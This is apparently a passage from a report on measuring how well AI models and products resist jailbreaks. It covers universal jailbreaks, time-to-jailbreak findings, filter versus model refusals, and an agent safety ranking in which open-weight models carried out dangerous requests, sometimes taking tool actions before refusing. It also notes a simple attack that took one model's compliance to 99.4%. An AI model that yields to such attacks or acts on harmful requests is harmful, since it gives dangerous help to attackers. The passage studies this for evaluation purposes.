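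Differences between versions of one product are no easier to interpret. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced about as many or more on Grok 4.5. The developer may have trained the model on biological requests or added a filter for them.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system in time instead of money. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute jailbroke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so protection seems strongest where developers have worked hardest on it. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.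 Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, had found that attacks by other language models succeeded less often on more capable targets. The two findings need not conflict, because filters and targeted safety work can make one product more resistant than another whose underlying model is equally capable.

Davies also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Closed products can have filters that a downloaded model lacks, so the ratio doesn't show that closed models are better trained.

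Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt on a request about chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 49 on GPT.

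### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

Recording which layer stopped each attack can reduce the attribution problem. The company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026, and its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface.

The index combines five sets of tests, four of them from public evaluations, including OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. Each model receives harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. A new version could therefore score higher by resisting more attacks or just by answering more harmless questions,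 and a study of safety training needs to separate these two changes.

Even when testers know whether the filter or the model stopped each attack, they can't tell how the model would have responded to the attacks the filter blocked. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40, 10 succeed and the product's ASR is 10%. The model's own ASR could be anywhere from 10%, if it would have refused all 60 blocked attacks, to 70%, if it would have complied with them all. The model refused 75% of the attacks that reached it, but that rate may not hold for the blocked ones, because the filter may have removed the attacks that were easiest to recognise. Only a test with the filter off can narrow the range, and for a closed product that normally requires the developer's cooperation.

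Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. These are the conditions a motivated attacker would face, but ranking the two groups together compares the combined effect of training and filters in closed models with the effect of training alone in open ones.

### Open-weight models without filters

Tests of open-weight models come closer to measuring the effect of safety training itself, because researchers can run the weights without filters or other added safeguards. Training also matters more for these models because users can leave out any filter the developer recommends.

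Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking of AI agents in December 2026. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, most of which a model should refuse outright. It gave them to 15 open-weight models that could use tools in an isolated environment, and each model tried each request five times. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs, and they carried out 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. Rates for single runs ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

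Over five runs, MiniMax's rate rose to 68.3%. It would have reached about 95% if every request had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, so the model must consistently refuse a sizeable group of requests. The models complied in 26.9% of runs when they began by using a tool and in 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, they took an action before refusing, which a judge that read only the final answer would miss.

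These were requests for dangerous help rather than jailbreaks, and good behaviour on such requests can be a very poor guide to resistance under attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked second by Arena, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under a simple attack.

The 15 models differ in pretraining, size and safety data, so even without filters their ranking can't show the effect of any one constraint. Getting the training right matters more for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw a weak version. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that unskilled users can reuse a single attack on many requests and that developers cannot patch copies already downloaded.
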